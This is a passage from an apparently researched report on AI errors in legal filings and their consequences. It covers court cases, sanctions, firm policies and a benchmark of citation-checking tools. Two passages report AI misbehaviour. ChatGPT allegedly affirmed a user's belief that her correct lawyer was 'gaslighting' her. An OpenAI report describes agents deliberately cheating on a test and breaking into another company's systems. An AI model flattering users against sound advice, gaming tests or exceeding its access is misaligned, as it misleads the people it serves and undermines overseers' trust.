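Anthropic's exception for general information covers "explaining what a law says" without applying it to the individual's circumstances. It does not fit the tenant's situation well, because the tenant can already find the law's text online and needs to know how it applies to a particular lease.

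The benefits are also hard to count, because a court may write an opinion about a fake case but has no reason to write one about an adequate AI-assisted response. To measure the benefits, researchers would have to compare outcomes for similar litigants with and without the tools.

Courts can provide some help. Pierga describes a chatbot in the federal Northern District of New York that guides users through procedures, and a similar one that Alaska's courts developed with the legal technology company LawDroid. Alaska is also teaching clerks, librarians and help-center staff to accept that people use AI and to direct them to reliable court resources. These services give litigants somewhere to ask questions without paying a lawyer, but they are not professional review of a draft. They also require money and staff time that courts may not have.

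### Holding the tool makers responsible

The US Federal Trade Commission has used consumer protection law against DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot service as a "robot lawyer". The commission's order bars the company from claiming, without evidence, that the service performs like a real lawyer. With this approach, the commission can act against exaggerated advertising without deciding whether software can practice law. The approach is less useful against a general chatbot whose provider tells users in its terms not to rely on it for professional advice.

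The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March 2026, seeking to hold it responsible for what ChatGPT wrote. The lawsuit arose from Nippon's dispute with Graciela Dela Torre. She worked for a logistics firm insured through Nippon, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. In January 2024 she settled a claim for long-term disability benefits and gave up the right to sue over it again.

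Nippon alleges the following. About a year after the settlement, Dela Torre asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he explained that the agreement ruled it out. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and it replied that she was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* lists 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case. After the judge refused to reopen it, she used ChatGPT to bring a new suit. Kalish puts the total at more than 60 filings across two cases, with one fabricated citation in them.

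Unlike a tenant with no one to ask, Dela Torre had a lawyer, and if Nippon's account is right, his advice was correct and the chatbot's was wrong. The fabricated citation was a minor part of the alleged harm. Nippon complains mainly about the number of filings and the fact that she made them at all, so checking every citation would not have prevented most of the cost.

Nippon says it spent $300,000 responding, according to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*. It also wants $10 million in punitive damages, a declaration that ChatGPT practiced law without a license, and a permanent ban on it giving legal advice to individuals, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the court process, and breaking Illinois's law on who may practice law.

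In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill to apply. The company argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own case could decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also pointed out that users agree not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice.

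That agreement may not help OpenAI much. Dela Torre accepted it as a user, but Nippon is suing over losses it suffered as her opponent. The terms could still be evidence that OpenAI did not encourage people to rely on ChatGPT for legal advice. OpenAI's court filing makes that harder to argue, because it also describes ChatGPT as "a helpful tool and research aid that advances access to justice".

Kalish thinks OpenAI is trying to have it both ways by praising ChatGPT's usefulness in legal work while describing it as a predictor of words. Both descriptions can be true, since a tool can help litigants without understanding law, as a book of forms does. But ChatGPT differs from a book of forms when a user uploads a lawyer's letter and asks whether to believe it, because a book cannot respond to the letter.

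The parties also disagree about intent. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract or aid an abuse of process. Nippon replies that OpenAI, not ChatGPT, is the defendant, that a manufacturer is responsible for its product and that OpenAI showed intent through the way it trained the model. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations.

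Nippon supported its argument with a report in which OpenAI said its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal and as acting deliberately to cheat on a test. The report weakens the claim that these models merely predict words. It is weaker evidence that anyone intended to undo an insurance settlement, because an agent trying to cheat on a test is very different from a chatbot answering a customer.

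Illinois has a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services and an older law against unlicensed people practicing law. Kalish considers the 1917 law the obvious fit for the licensing claim, but Nippon did not invoke it. If the court holds that the older law covers only people, it may leave open whether a company that offers a chatbot breaks the 1917 law.

The older law's purpose also fits Nippon's position imperfectly. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a legal paper signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. It saw the licensing requirement as protecting the litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". On that view, Dela Torre would have the strongest complaint about ChatGPT's advice, but OpenAI's liability limit and arbitration clause would apply to that claim.

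Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the failure lay in the product's design, and that neither better accuracy nor a disclaimer would have fixed it. It proposes building systems that provide legal information but refuse to practice law. A refusal might have sent Dela Torre back to her lawyer, but it would leave the tenant with an unanswered eviction suit unless the system could pass the question to a qualified person the tenant could afford.

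The case was still pending in October 2026. If Nippon won damages but not the ban, OpenAI would have a financial reason to look for a narrower solution, such as detecting when a user has already settled a claim or when a court has rejected the same argument. A ban on legal advice to individuals would protect opponents from cases like Dela Torre's, but would also take the tool away from people who have no other help.

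## Why lawyers' review misses errors

Lawyers have legal training and paid databases, which most self-represented litigants lack, and many have colleagues who can read a draft before it goes out. Five lawyers from three firms still signed papers containing invented law in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. Judge Julie Robinson described how this happened, using sworn statements from all five.

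### Five signatures in Kansas

Lexos claimed that the retailer Overstock had infringed three patents on changing the image of a cursor on a website. The two sides had agreed that "cursor image" meant a movable image that also shows where the user can enter something, but Lexos's technical expert left out the second half of that definition. In June 2025 Overstock asked Robinson to exclude the expert's testimony. It also asked her to rule in its favor without a trial, arguing that Lexos could not prove infringement without him. Lexos had until July 7 to respond to both requests.

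Sandeep Seth, who had practiced for more than thirty years, wrote most of the response about the expert. He ran a one-lawyer firm and mostly worked alongside other firms. After writing a first draft on June 28, he used ChatGPT "as a shortcut" to find supporting decisions. For the second draft, he told it to act as a judge and write an order denying Overstock's motion, with supporting case law. Like Steven Schwartz in *Mata*, he specified the conclusion and asked for authorities to support it. He did not check the results or tell his colleagues where they came from.

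| Lawyer | What he did with the papers | What he assumed | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth, drafter | Added ChatGPT's cases without opening them | That he would check them before filing, or perhaps already had | $5,000 fine, loss of permission to appear in the court, a report to his licensing authorities, and a certificate of new checking procedures |
| Michael Doell, associate at Buether Joe | Drafted other sections; added exhibit numbers and fixed typos in Seth's draft | That he was not expected to review a senior lawyer's case law | None beyond a public admonishment |
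| Kenneth Kula, senior counsel at Buether Joe | Did not read them; he worked on a different response and was on vacation abroad when they were filed | That Seth was responsible for research, review and filing | $3,000 fine |
| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer and head of Buether Joe | Did not look at them | That Seth was responsible for them | $3,000 fine and a certificate of new checking procedures |
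| David Cooper, local counsel | Read them on the day they were due but did not check the citations | That Seth and Doell had made sure the citations were accurate | $1,000 fine |

Robinson found that all five had broken Rule 11 and admonished them publicly. Although the papers carried five names, nobody had reviewed them thoroughly, and none of the five had asked anyone else to check the citations. Seth's colleagues relied on his experience, and Cooper relied on both Seth and Doell, even though Doell had been told only to make minor edits.

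The review by Cooper, the local lawyer in the case, shows the limits of careful reading. The court requires out-of-state lawyers to appear with a local lawyer, who must sign their papers and participate meaningfully in the case. Before an earlier filing, Cooper noticed an incomplete citation, found the case and corrected it. In July he read both papers in full, but no quotation or citation caught his attention. A person in a hurry may leave out a page number, but a language model usually supplies a complete citation whether or not the case exists. Looking for citations that seem wrong therefore works better on human mistakes than on a model's.

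Robinson listed eleven problems in the response about the expert. Only one involved a wholly invented case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, whose case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson had handled. Another citation gave the wrong court, year and reporter for a real decision. Seven of the problems involved invented quotations, and another involved the Supreme Court's words being credited to a lower court. The response also misstated what several real decisions had held.

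Some of those decisions hurt Lexos. Seth cited *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* to show that courts may admit an expert who used a partly wrong definition of a patent's terms. But the appeals court in that case had upheld the exclusion of testimony because the testimony relied on a wrong definition. Anyone who opened the decision to check the quotation could have found this before Overstock did.

Overstock's lawyers attached a table of the errors to their reply. Eight days later, Lexos asked to file a corrected brief with added authority and argument. Robinson did not learn of the problem until she reviewed that request months later, because no entry in the court's list of filings mentioned it. She let Lexos delete the false material but not replace it, which left the brief with only three of its case citations.

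The lawyers stressed that they had not acted in bad faith, and four of them had not known about ChatGPT. In New York, where *Mata* arose, that might have protected them from Rule 11 sanctions imposed on a judge's own initiative. But Judge Robinson's court asks whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document, even when the judge starts the proceedings. She wrote that Kula and Joe could have left their names off. Cooper accepted that he should have checked and volunteered to stop serving as local counsel for a year. His fine was a third of theirs, in part because Kula and Joe had not accepted responsibility.

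### An outline that passed between two firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, two firms worked on the plaintiff's ten-page brief, and each left the checking to the other. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, had to decide which documents State Farm could withhold as privileged. He was serving as special master, an outside official who handles part of a case for the court. His order and the lawyers' declarations, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), describe how the brief was written.

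Trent Copeland, of the firm Ellis George, used several AI tools to produce an outline. He emailed it to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates, which also represented the plaintiff, without saying where the citations came from. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and believed the sources were "already cite checked". The associate verified the additional cases he found on Westlaw. The partner made general comments and presumed someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland then said his firm would finalize and file the brief.

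The associate verified the cases he found himself, so he clearly knew how, and he skipped only those that came from a lawyer he trusted. In the combined draft, nothing distinguished the checked citations from the unchecked ones. A note beside each citation naming who had opened the case would have shown which ones still needed checking.

About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner could not confirm two authorities and emailed the lawyers on the day they filed the brief. Later that day, the lawyers sent a new version that fixed those two citations but still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The K&L Gates partner thought the trouble most likely came from formatting and submission problems. He and the associate checked every citation only after Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain themselves.

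Wilner suggested that resubmitting the defective brief was the worst of these failures. He struck the plaintiff's briefs and ordered the two firms to pay the defense $31,100. He also denied her motion for the documents she wanted, although she had done nothing wrong. He called the affair a "collective debacle" and did not penalize any individual lawyer.

Judge Robinson fined lawyers in proportion to their fault, which gave each signer a reason to open the cited cases. Judge Wilner's order gives firms a reason to organize their checking, but a lawyer who expects the firm to pay may still leave it to someone else.

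### When local counsel gets the draft late

In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware treated a local lawyer more leniently than Robinson had treated Cooper. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a 2025 brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

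In January 2026, Judge Mark Kearney of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania also treated the drafting lawyer and her local co-counsel differently. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) describes at least eight false citations. Kearney ordered the drafting lawyer to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service and the local lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group.

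It seems fair to go easier on someone who had little time to check and admits the failure. But out-of-state lawyers usually control when local counsel receives a draft, so excusing local counsel from checking because it arrived late could remove the last reviewer before filing. A local lawyer can insist on receiving the draft earlier, ask for more time or refuse to sign. After Robinson ordered the Kansas lawyers in December 2025 to explain themselves, Cooper's firm began developing a policy that would require its lawyers to check every citation when they act as local counsel.

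### Firms that already had AI policies

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's leading firms, apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for AI hallucinations in an emergency motion it had filed on April 9 in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, caught the errors. According to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*, the motion also misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, which is available online.

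Sullivan & Cromwell told the judge that it had "comprehensive policies and training requirements" on AI. Its standard review process also did not detect the mistakes, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm's lawyers then reviewed all their other filings in the case and found no more errors they believed to be AI-related.

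Training did not prevent a similar failure at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware firm. Richard Rollo, a partner, signed a brief revised with the help of an AI tool. When the opponents pointed out invented quotations and false statements of law, he admitted that nobody had verified the AI output and attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. His corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He also complained that the opponents should have raised the problem with him before telling the court. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, replied that there was "nothing to negotiate" about false citations.

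Rollo chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger. The firm already had written rules on AI, and over 200 of its staff had received training. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use, and that he left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Brinsa notes that Rollo had to pay $2,500 himself, while the firm was not sanctioned.

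| Firm | Policy when the errors occurred | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Buether Joe (*Lexos*) | A ban on using AI to write court documents | The AI text came from a lawyer outside the firm |
| K&L Gates (*Lacey*) | No access to legal AI tools without training | The outline came from another firm |
| Richards, Layton & Finger (*Leiske*) | An AI policy and staff training | The people assigned to check the citations did not catch the errors |
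| Sullivan & Cromwell | AI policies, training and a standard review process | The review did not catch the errors |

The policies at Buether Joe and K&L Gates restricted what their own lawyers could use, so they did not cover AI text that arrived by email. Robinson wrote that a ban without training, enforcement or a verification procedure gave her no assurance against a repeat. She also rejected Seth's promise never to use AI to find cases again, because it did not address checking. A rule requiring someone to open every cited source, whoever supplied it, would have covered the drafts in both cases.

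The failures at the other two firms are harder to fix with another rule, because people there were already supposed to check. Rollo's correction and the K&L Gates lawyers' second brief each addressed the specific complaint without a new check of all the sources, which suggests one weakness in such checks. But these cases cannot show that policies are useless, because court records don't include the bad citations that a policy stopped before filing.

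### What the count of small firms shows

Sullivan & Cromwell is not typical of the firms in the public record. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases from Charlotin's database in which lawyers' filings contained known or suspected AI errors. The orders in those cases date from June 2023 to October 7, 2025. She identified 129 firms and government offices and looked up how many lawyers each had. When a firm had no website and a name such as "Law Office of Jane Smith", she sometimes had to guess that it had only one lawyer.

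Solo practices made up 65 of the 129 and firms with two to 25 lawyers another 51, which together is 90%. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers, including K&L Gates. Lawyers for plaintiffs were responsible in 56% of cases and lawyers for defendants in 31%. The rest, such as bankruptcies, fit neither category.

These figures do not show that small firms make such errors at a higher rate. For that, one would need to know how many documents firms of each size file. If small firms file a share *s* of all documents, their error rate relative to larger firms is

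(0.90 / 0.10) ÷ (*s* / (1 − *s*)).

If small firms file 90% of documents, the two groups have the same rate of faulty filings. If small firms file 75%, their rate is three times the other group's, and if they file 95%, it is about half. Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as "dominated by small and solo practices", so a large share of the cases would come from them even if firm size made no difference. The formula simplifies by treating each firm in her count as one faulty filing.

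The chance of appearing in the database may also vary with firm size. A large firm may have staff who correct errors before filing, which would be a real difference in quality. But it may also be better at resolving complaints privately before a judge writes about them, and much of its work may never reach a court. Small firms could still have a higher error rate because fewer people share the checking, but the number of cases in the database is not enough to establish this.

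The figures on tools have the same limitation. A tool was named in only 34 of the 114 cases. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved LexisNexis's. ChatGPT may lead simply because more lawyers use it. Judges and lawyers may also be more likely to name a tool they have heard of.

### Trust in machines, trust in colleagues

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* that a model's persuasive, human-like prose encourages this bias in legal work. That could explain why Seth and Copeland passed along citations they had not opened. It cannot explain what Doell, Cooper and the K&L Gates lawyers did, because they were trusting experienced colleagues and did not know that a machine had been involved.

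Before language models, that trust was less risky. A lawyer who cited a case had usually found it somewhere, so the case existed even if the lawyer had misread it. With a chatbot, a respected lawyer can send colleagues a page of authorities that nobody has seen. Wilner wrote that Copeland had put the K&L Gates lawyers "in harm's way" by not telling them how he had made the outline. Telling colleagues might therefore be more useful than telling the court, because colleagues can still correct the draft.

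*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), a randomized trial with upper-level law students, gives some evidence on how people handle AI output. The students completed six legal tasks using Vincent AI (a retrieval-augmented product for lawyers), o1-preview (a general OpenAI model) or no AI. AI significantly raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by roughly 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

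Students who used Vincent AI submitted about as many hallucinations as those who worked without AI. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but submitted more hallucinations. They could have removed the false material before submitting it, so their review failed to catch it. This result is consistent with automation bias but does not prove it, because o1-preview may have given its users more false statements to catch. The result also may not apply to lawyers using current models, because students do not risk losing a license and both tools are older.

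In Google's trial, experienced patent lawyers who had used the AI tool later did better, on average, at reviewing without it. This counts against the view that using AI makes people careless. However, lawyers who know that researchers will grade their review may read more closely than lawyers with a filing due that afternoon.

Time pressure comes up in most of the court cases. Cooper received the Kansas papers on their due date, the California lawyers had a noon deadline, and Sullivan & Cromwell was filing an emergency motion. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc.*, another patent case, a small-firm lawyer had used AI to ease his workload. He told the court about the errors himself, and Judge Choe-Groves did not sanction him.

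Lawyers facing sanctions have a reason to emphasize their deadlines, and the details of their cases do not always support that explanation. Seth had nine days between his first draft and the deadline. His mother and aunt were in the hospital then and died within weeks, and Robinson accepted that this had affected him badly. But she said he could have asked for an extension or told one of his co-counsel that he needed help. A better test of time pressure would give lawyers drafts with planted errors and vary both the deadline and whether they know that AI wrote the text.

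### Can full checking use up the time saved?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that the more efficiently AI produces legal work, the more its output needs manual checking. Lawyers must do this checking because they have duties to be honest with courts and not mislead them. Yuvaraj concludes that the net value of AI to lawyers will often be negligible.

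A made-up example based on the size of the *Lacey* brief shows how this could happen. Suppose a lawyer working by hand needs 14 hours to find and read 27 cases and eight hours to write the brief, for a total of 22 hours. With AI, drafting takes one hour and revising takes three. Opening and reading each case takes 20 minutes, or nine hours for all 27. If nine of the citations are wrong, as in *Lacey*, and each takes 40 minutes to replace, that adds six hours, bringing the total to 19.

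| How the lawyer works | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 22 hours | None |
| With AI, checking everything and replacing nine bad citations | 19 hours | 3 hours |
| With AI, checking everything and finding no errors | 13 hours | 9 hours |
| With AI, checking nothing | 4 hours | 18 hours |

With these numbers, a careful lawyer saves only three hours, which supports Yuvaraj's argument. A lawyer who skips the check saves six times as much (last row) and may never be caught, so skipping it is tempting. A client who expects AI to cut the bill by 80% is in effect asking the lawyer to skip the check.

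The best reply is that much of the checking is not extra work, because a lawyer who writes a brief by hand also has to read the cases. The fair comparison is therefore between total times, as in the table. With more accurate tools, fewer citations need replacing, although someone still has to open every citation. In the example, AI saves nine hours when every citation is right.

The paradox is also weaker for work that is easier to check than to produce. A lawyer who knows a client's business can quickly see whether a model has rearranged the facts correctly. The ABA's ethics opinion allows lighter checking for some tasks of this kind. In the Google trial, AI improved the drafts, which may justify using it even when it saves no time.

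Yuvaraj's argument is strongest for court filings that depend on many authorities, especially when the model chose them. Reading 27 cited cases can show whether they support the brief, but not whether the model missed a more important decision or one that goes the other way. A lawyer who did the research by hand might have found such a decision, so a thorough check of the draft can still require new research.

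### Judges' chambers

Two federal judges had to withdraw or replace faulty AI-assisted decisions in July 2025. In New Jersey, Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in a securities case that contained invented quotations and misdescribed rulings, and that attributed to the defendants statements they had never made. He did so after a defense lawyer wrote to the court about the errors, although Gultekin-Várkonyi credits Neals with detecting them. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate issued an order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programs in schools. The order named people who were not parties and misquoted the law, and Wingate replaced it after the state's lawyers questioned it.

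The judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October. Neals wrote that an intern had violated the chambers' policy by using ChatGPT for legal research. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order. In both chambers, the draft went out before the usual review was complete.

These failures resemble the ones in law firms. A junior person used the tool, the judge whose name was on the decision missed the errors, and outside lawyers caught them. Neals's policy against AI, like Buether Joe's, did not ensure that someone checked the draft.

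Rule 11 covers papers that lawyers and parties present to a court, not the judge's own orders. A party who finds an invented quotation in an order can appeal or ask the judge to correct it, but the order may already be in force. Errors can also reach an order through a lawyer's brief. Wilner wrote that the false authorities in *Lacey* had at least intrigued him and that he had almost included them in an order. He looked them up to learn more and discovered that they were false.

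## Checking AI drafts with software

Brian Mitchell, a San Francisco patent lawyer, used AI to check the quotations in an AI-assisted document before he filed it in a Pennsylvania federal court in April 2025. He asked the model that had supplied the quotations to confirm them, then gave the results to a second AI tool. Only two of his 48 citations to the patents' text and history were real.

### Magpul v. Mission First Tactical

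Mitchell represented Magpul Industries, a maker of firearms accessories, which had accused Mission First Tactical of infringing its patents on ammunition magazines. Before a patent trial, the judge decides what the disputed words in the claims mean, a step called claim construction. Each side proposes definitions and supports them with evidence from the "intrinsic record", which consists of the patent and its prosecution history. The prosecution history is the correspondence between the applicant and the patent examiner, and what the applicant said in it can settle what a claim covers.

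One dispute concerned the follower, the part that pushes cartridges up through the magazine. It has prongs, or tines, that meet guide rails on the inside walls. Mission First Tactical wanted the patent claim to require continuous contact between the tines and the rails, while Magpul wanted occasional contact to be enough. Magpul Industries and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Claim Construction Chart* (2025) quotes Magpul as telling the examiner in 2014 that the interaction "does not require continuous engagement", which would have been strong evidence for Magpul. But Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that none of the 26 quotations from the prosecution history was real.

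A careful reader might have become suspicious without opening the patents. Magpul's half of the chart quotes three different sentences from overlapping lines of the same column (33–36, 35–38 and 36–39), which could hardly hold all three. The quotations also give the follower the reference number 60 in some places and 16 in another.

Two weeks after the filing, Mission First Tactical's lawyers told Mitchell about problems with two of the ten disputed terms. He checked the rest, found that the problems were much more widespread, and sent out a corrected chart the next day. He took full responsibility in Magpul Industries and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Status Report* (2025) and wrote that the second AI system had failed to identify the extent of the problem. At a hearing ten days later, he described both tools as "top of the line" and said that the first had reported that the quotations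 were verbatim and the second had "compounded the problem".

Steven Schwartz had also asked the model that supplied *Varghese* to confirm that the case was real, but Mitchell had uploaded the documents to the first tool. It is unclear whether the second tool had them, and without them it could assess only whether the quotations were plausible. An ordinary word search of the documents would have been more reliable than either tool, because it shows whether the exact words appear.

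Magpul put other lawyers in charge of the case. Mission First Tactical's lawyer estimated the cost of unraveling the errors at around $10,000, and the judge encouraged the company to ask for sanctions. The USPTO also acted against Mitchell, although he had filed the chart in court, not with the office. In August 2026 it posted a final order publicly reprimanding him (Nikolaidis, 2026, *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*). In March 2025 the office had reprimanded another lawyer, Anthony Matos, and required him to take two courses on AI, but *The Citation Snafu* found it hard to tell whether he had used AI. Mitchell's use of AI is clearer, and Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, treats his case as a lesson about relying on a second AI.

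### How a citation checker works

Citation-checking software divides the job into small questions and answers most of them from documents instead of a model's memory. Liu and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who sorted citation errors into five types, tested such a system and published some of its logs. One log concerns a brief arguing that an immediate appeal would not "swallow the final judgment rule" or impose "institutional costs". The brief cited only "*Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09".

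| Step | What the software does | What happened with *Mohawk* |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Finds each citation and the quotation or claim attached to it | It found a short name, two quotations and two page numbers, but no first page |
| Look up | Searches a database for the volume and page | Page 608 gave no match because it falls inside the opinion; page 599 gave one |
| Match the name | Compares the name in the brief with the name in the database | The case was *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* |
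| Open the opinion | Downloads the text | The text had no page markers |
| Test the quotation | Searches the text for the quoted words | Both phrases were there |
| Test the pincite | Looks for the words on the cited page | It could not confirm the page |
| Test the holding | Compares the opinion with the brief's claim | It judged the two consistent |

Ordinary code can handle most of the early steps, since a citation has a fixed format and a database either contains it or does not. Checking whether a brief states a holding correctly requires a language model or a person, because the brief can describe an opinion correctly without using any of its words.

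The *Mohawk* log also shows why a checker needs a third verdict besides "correct" and "false". The software left the page number as pending and did not flag it. With only two verdicts, it would have had to mark the number correct or false without access to the page.

Problems often arise when the lookup finds nothing. Another brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, which CourtListener does not have. The software searched the web, found a court document citing the case by the same number, and marked the citation as correct. The software was right, but a document that repeats a citation is weaker evidence than the decision itself, because court documents also repeat invented citations such as *Varghese*.

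### How many planted errors the checkers found

Measuring a checker's accuracy requires text whose errors are already known. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs and planted errors in half of the excerpts. The briefs were filed between 2012 and 2021, so AI is unlikely to have written them. They added the 300 AI-written holdings from Dahl and colleagues' study that they had rechecked in Westlaw. The combined 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error.

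The researchers then tested five models on 390 of the excerpts. Each model could take up to 30 steps per excerpt. It could search CourtListener and the web, open opinions and search inside them, and it kept a written record of what it had confirmed. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, with Opus 4.8. Recall is the share of real errors a checker finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors.

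| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Search helped GPT-5 find many more errors, but most of its flags were still false alarms, while three-quarters of Claude Code's flags were correct. Both tools' results varied greatly with the type of error.

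| Error | How the researchers planted it | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Substituted a reporter that does not exist, with random numbers | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | Gave a citation the name or number of another real case | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | Moved the page to an earlier one in the same opinion | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
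| Misstated holding | Had a model change the meaning, and added the AI-written holdings | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The perfect score for nonexistent cases needs some caution because one of the planted citations, "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", names a reporter that does not exist, while chatbots usually invent cases in real reporters. If the invented number leads to some other case, as it did for *Varghese*, the error resembles a mismatched name, which GPT-5 also caught every time. An invented Westlaw number would be harder to catch, because a free database cannot distinguish it from a real one. The benchmark contains no planted errors of that kind because the researchers altered only citations that CourtListener had.

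But some of the planted misquotations may be harder to catch than real ones. One changes "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions", which leaves the meaning intact. The invented quotations in court filings often have no counterpart in the opinion, so even a loose search for similar wording would find nothing.

GPT-5 missed some errors for reasons unrelated to law. It ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, and in 39.7% of them it repeated a lookup it had already made. Of the missed errors the researchers examined, 36.7% were still unchecked when GPT-5 ran out of steps. It missed another 30.6% because it stopped early, returned its answer in the wrong format or overlooked part of the text. These faults would matter more in a full brief. The typical excerpt had two citations and none had more than 17, whereas the longest brief the researchers collected had 193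 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

The software also found over ten mistakes by the original lawyers. One brief cited volume 216 of a reporter instead of volume 276, and another misspelled the name of the Supreme Court case *Plyler v. Doe*. A lawyer reading for sense would easily miss either error.

### Closed databases and missing page numbers

Both checkers did worst on pincites. A better model would not entirely solve the problem, because 19.9% of the opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Court opinions are in the public domain, but the federal courts' online system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search.

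Gaps in the free databases also cause false alarms. The test excerpts contained 132 real citations that CourtListener did not have. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 from other sources and left 33 undecided. Claude Code often searched for the text of the decision instead of its number, which showed that the case existed but not that the number in the brief was correct.

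If a free checker wrongly flags a real case, a self-represented litigant could delete the citation and weaken their argument. The nonprofit CanLII offers free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, with nearly complete coverage since 2001. An Ontario tribunal wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues point out that American courts cannot assume that checking is this easy.

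### False alarms when errors are rare

At the benchmark's rates, in a set of drafts with 100 real errors, GPT-5 would find 84 and raise about 122 false alarms (84.4 ÷ 0.408 is about 207 flags in total). Claude Code would find 63 and raise about 20 false alarms. A reviewer who chose GPT-5 would catch 21 or 22 more errors but have to check about 102 more false alarms against the sources, roughly five for each extra error.

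That trade-off suits a lawyer about to sign a brief, because checking a false alarm takes a few minutes and a missed error can lead to a sanction. It is less suitable for a court clerk who screens hundreds of filings.

Both would see worse precision in practice. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error, far more than in most filings. Let *p* be the share of citations that are wrong, *r* the checker's recall and *f* the share of correct citations that it flags anyway. Then

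precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

As errors become rarer, *p* falls, but the checker keeps flagging the same share of correct citations. The published results imply an *f* of about 40% for GPT-5 and 6% for Claude Code. These are rough estimates that treat each flag as one citation and assume that the 390 test excerpts had the same share of errors as the whole set. The table applies these estimates to 1,000 citations.

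| Wrong citations per 1,000 | GPT-5: found / false alarms | GPT-5 precision | Claude Code: found / false alarms | Claude Code precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 (as in the benchmark) | 208 / 301 | 41% | 154 / 49 | 76% |
| 50 | 42 / 380 | 10% | 31 / 61 | 34% |
| 10 | 8 / 396 | 2% | 6 / 64 | 9% |

If one citation in a hundred were wrong, a reviewer checking GPT-5's flags would open nearly 50 correct sources for each real error. Few people would keep checking with the same care, and after many false alarms a clerk might dismiss a correct one. A fuller database would remove some of the false alarms. A court could also limit automatic screening to nonexistent cases and mismatched names, which a database lookup can identify, and leave quotations and holdings to the person reading the brief.

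### When none of the answers is right

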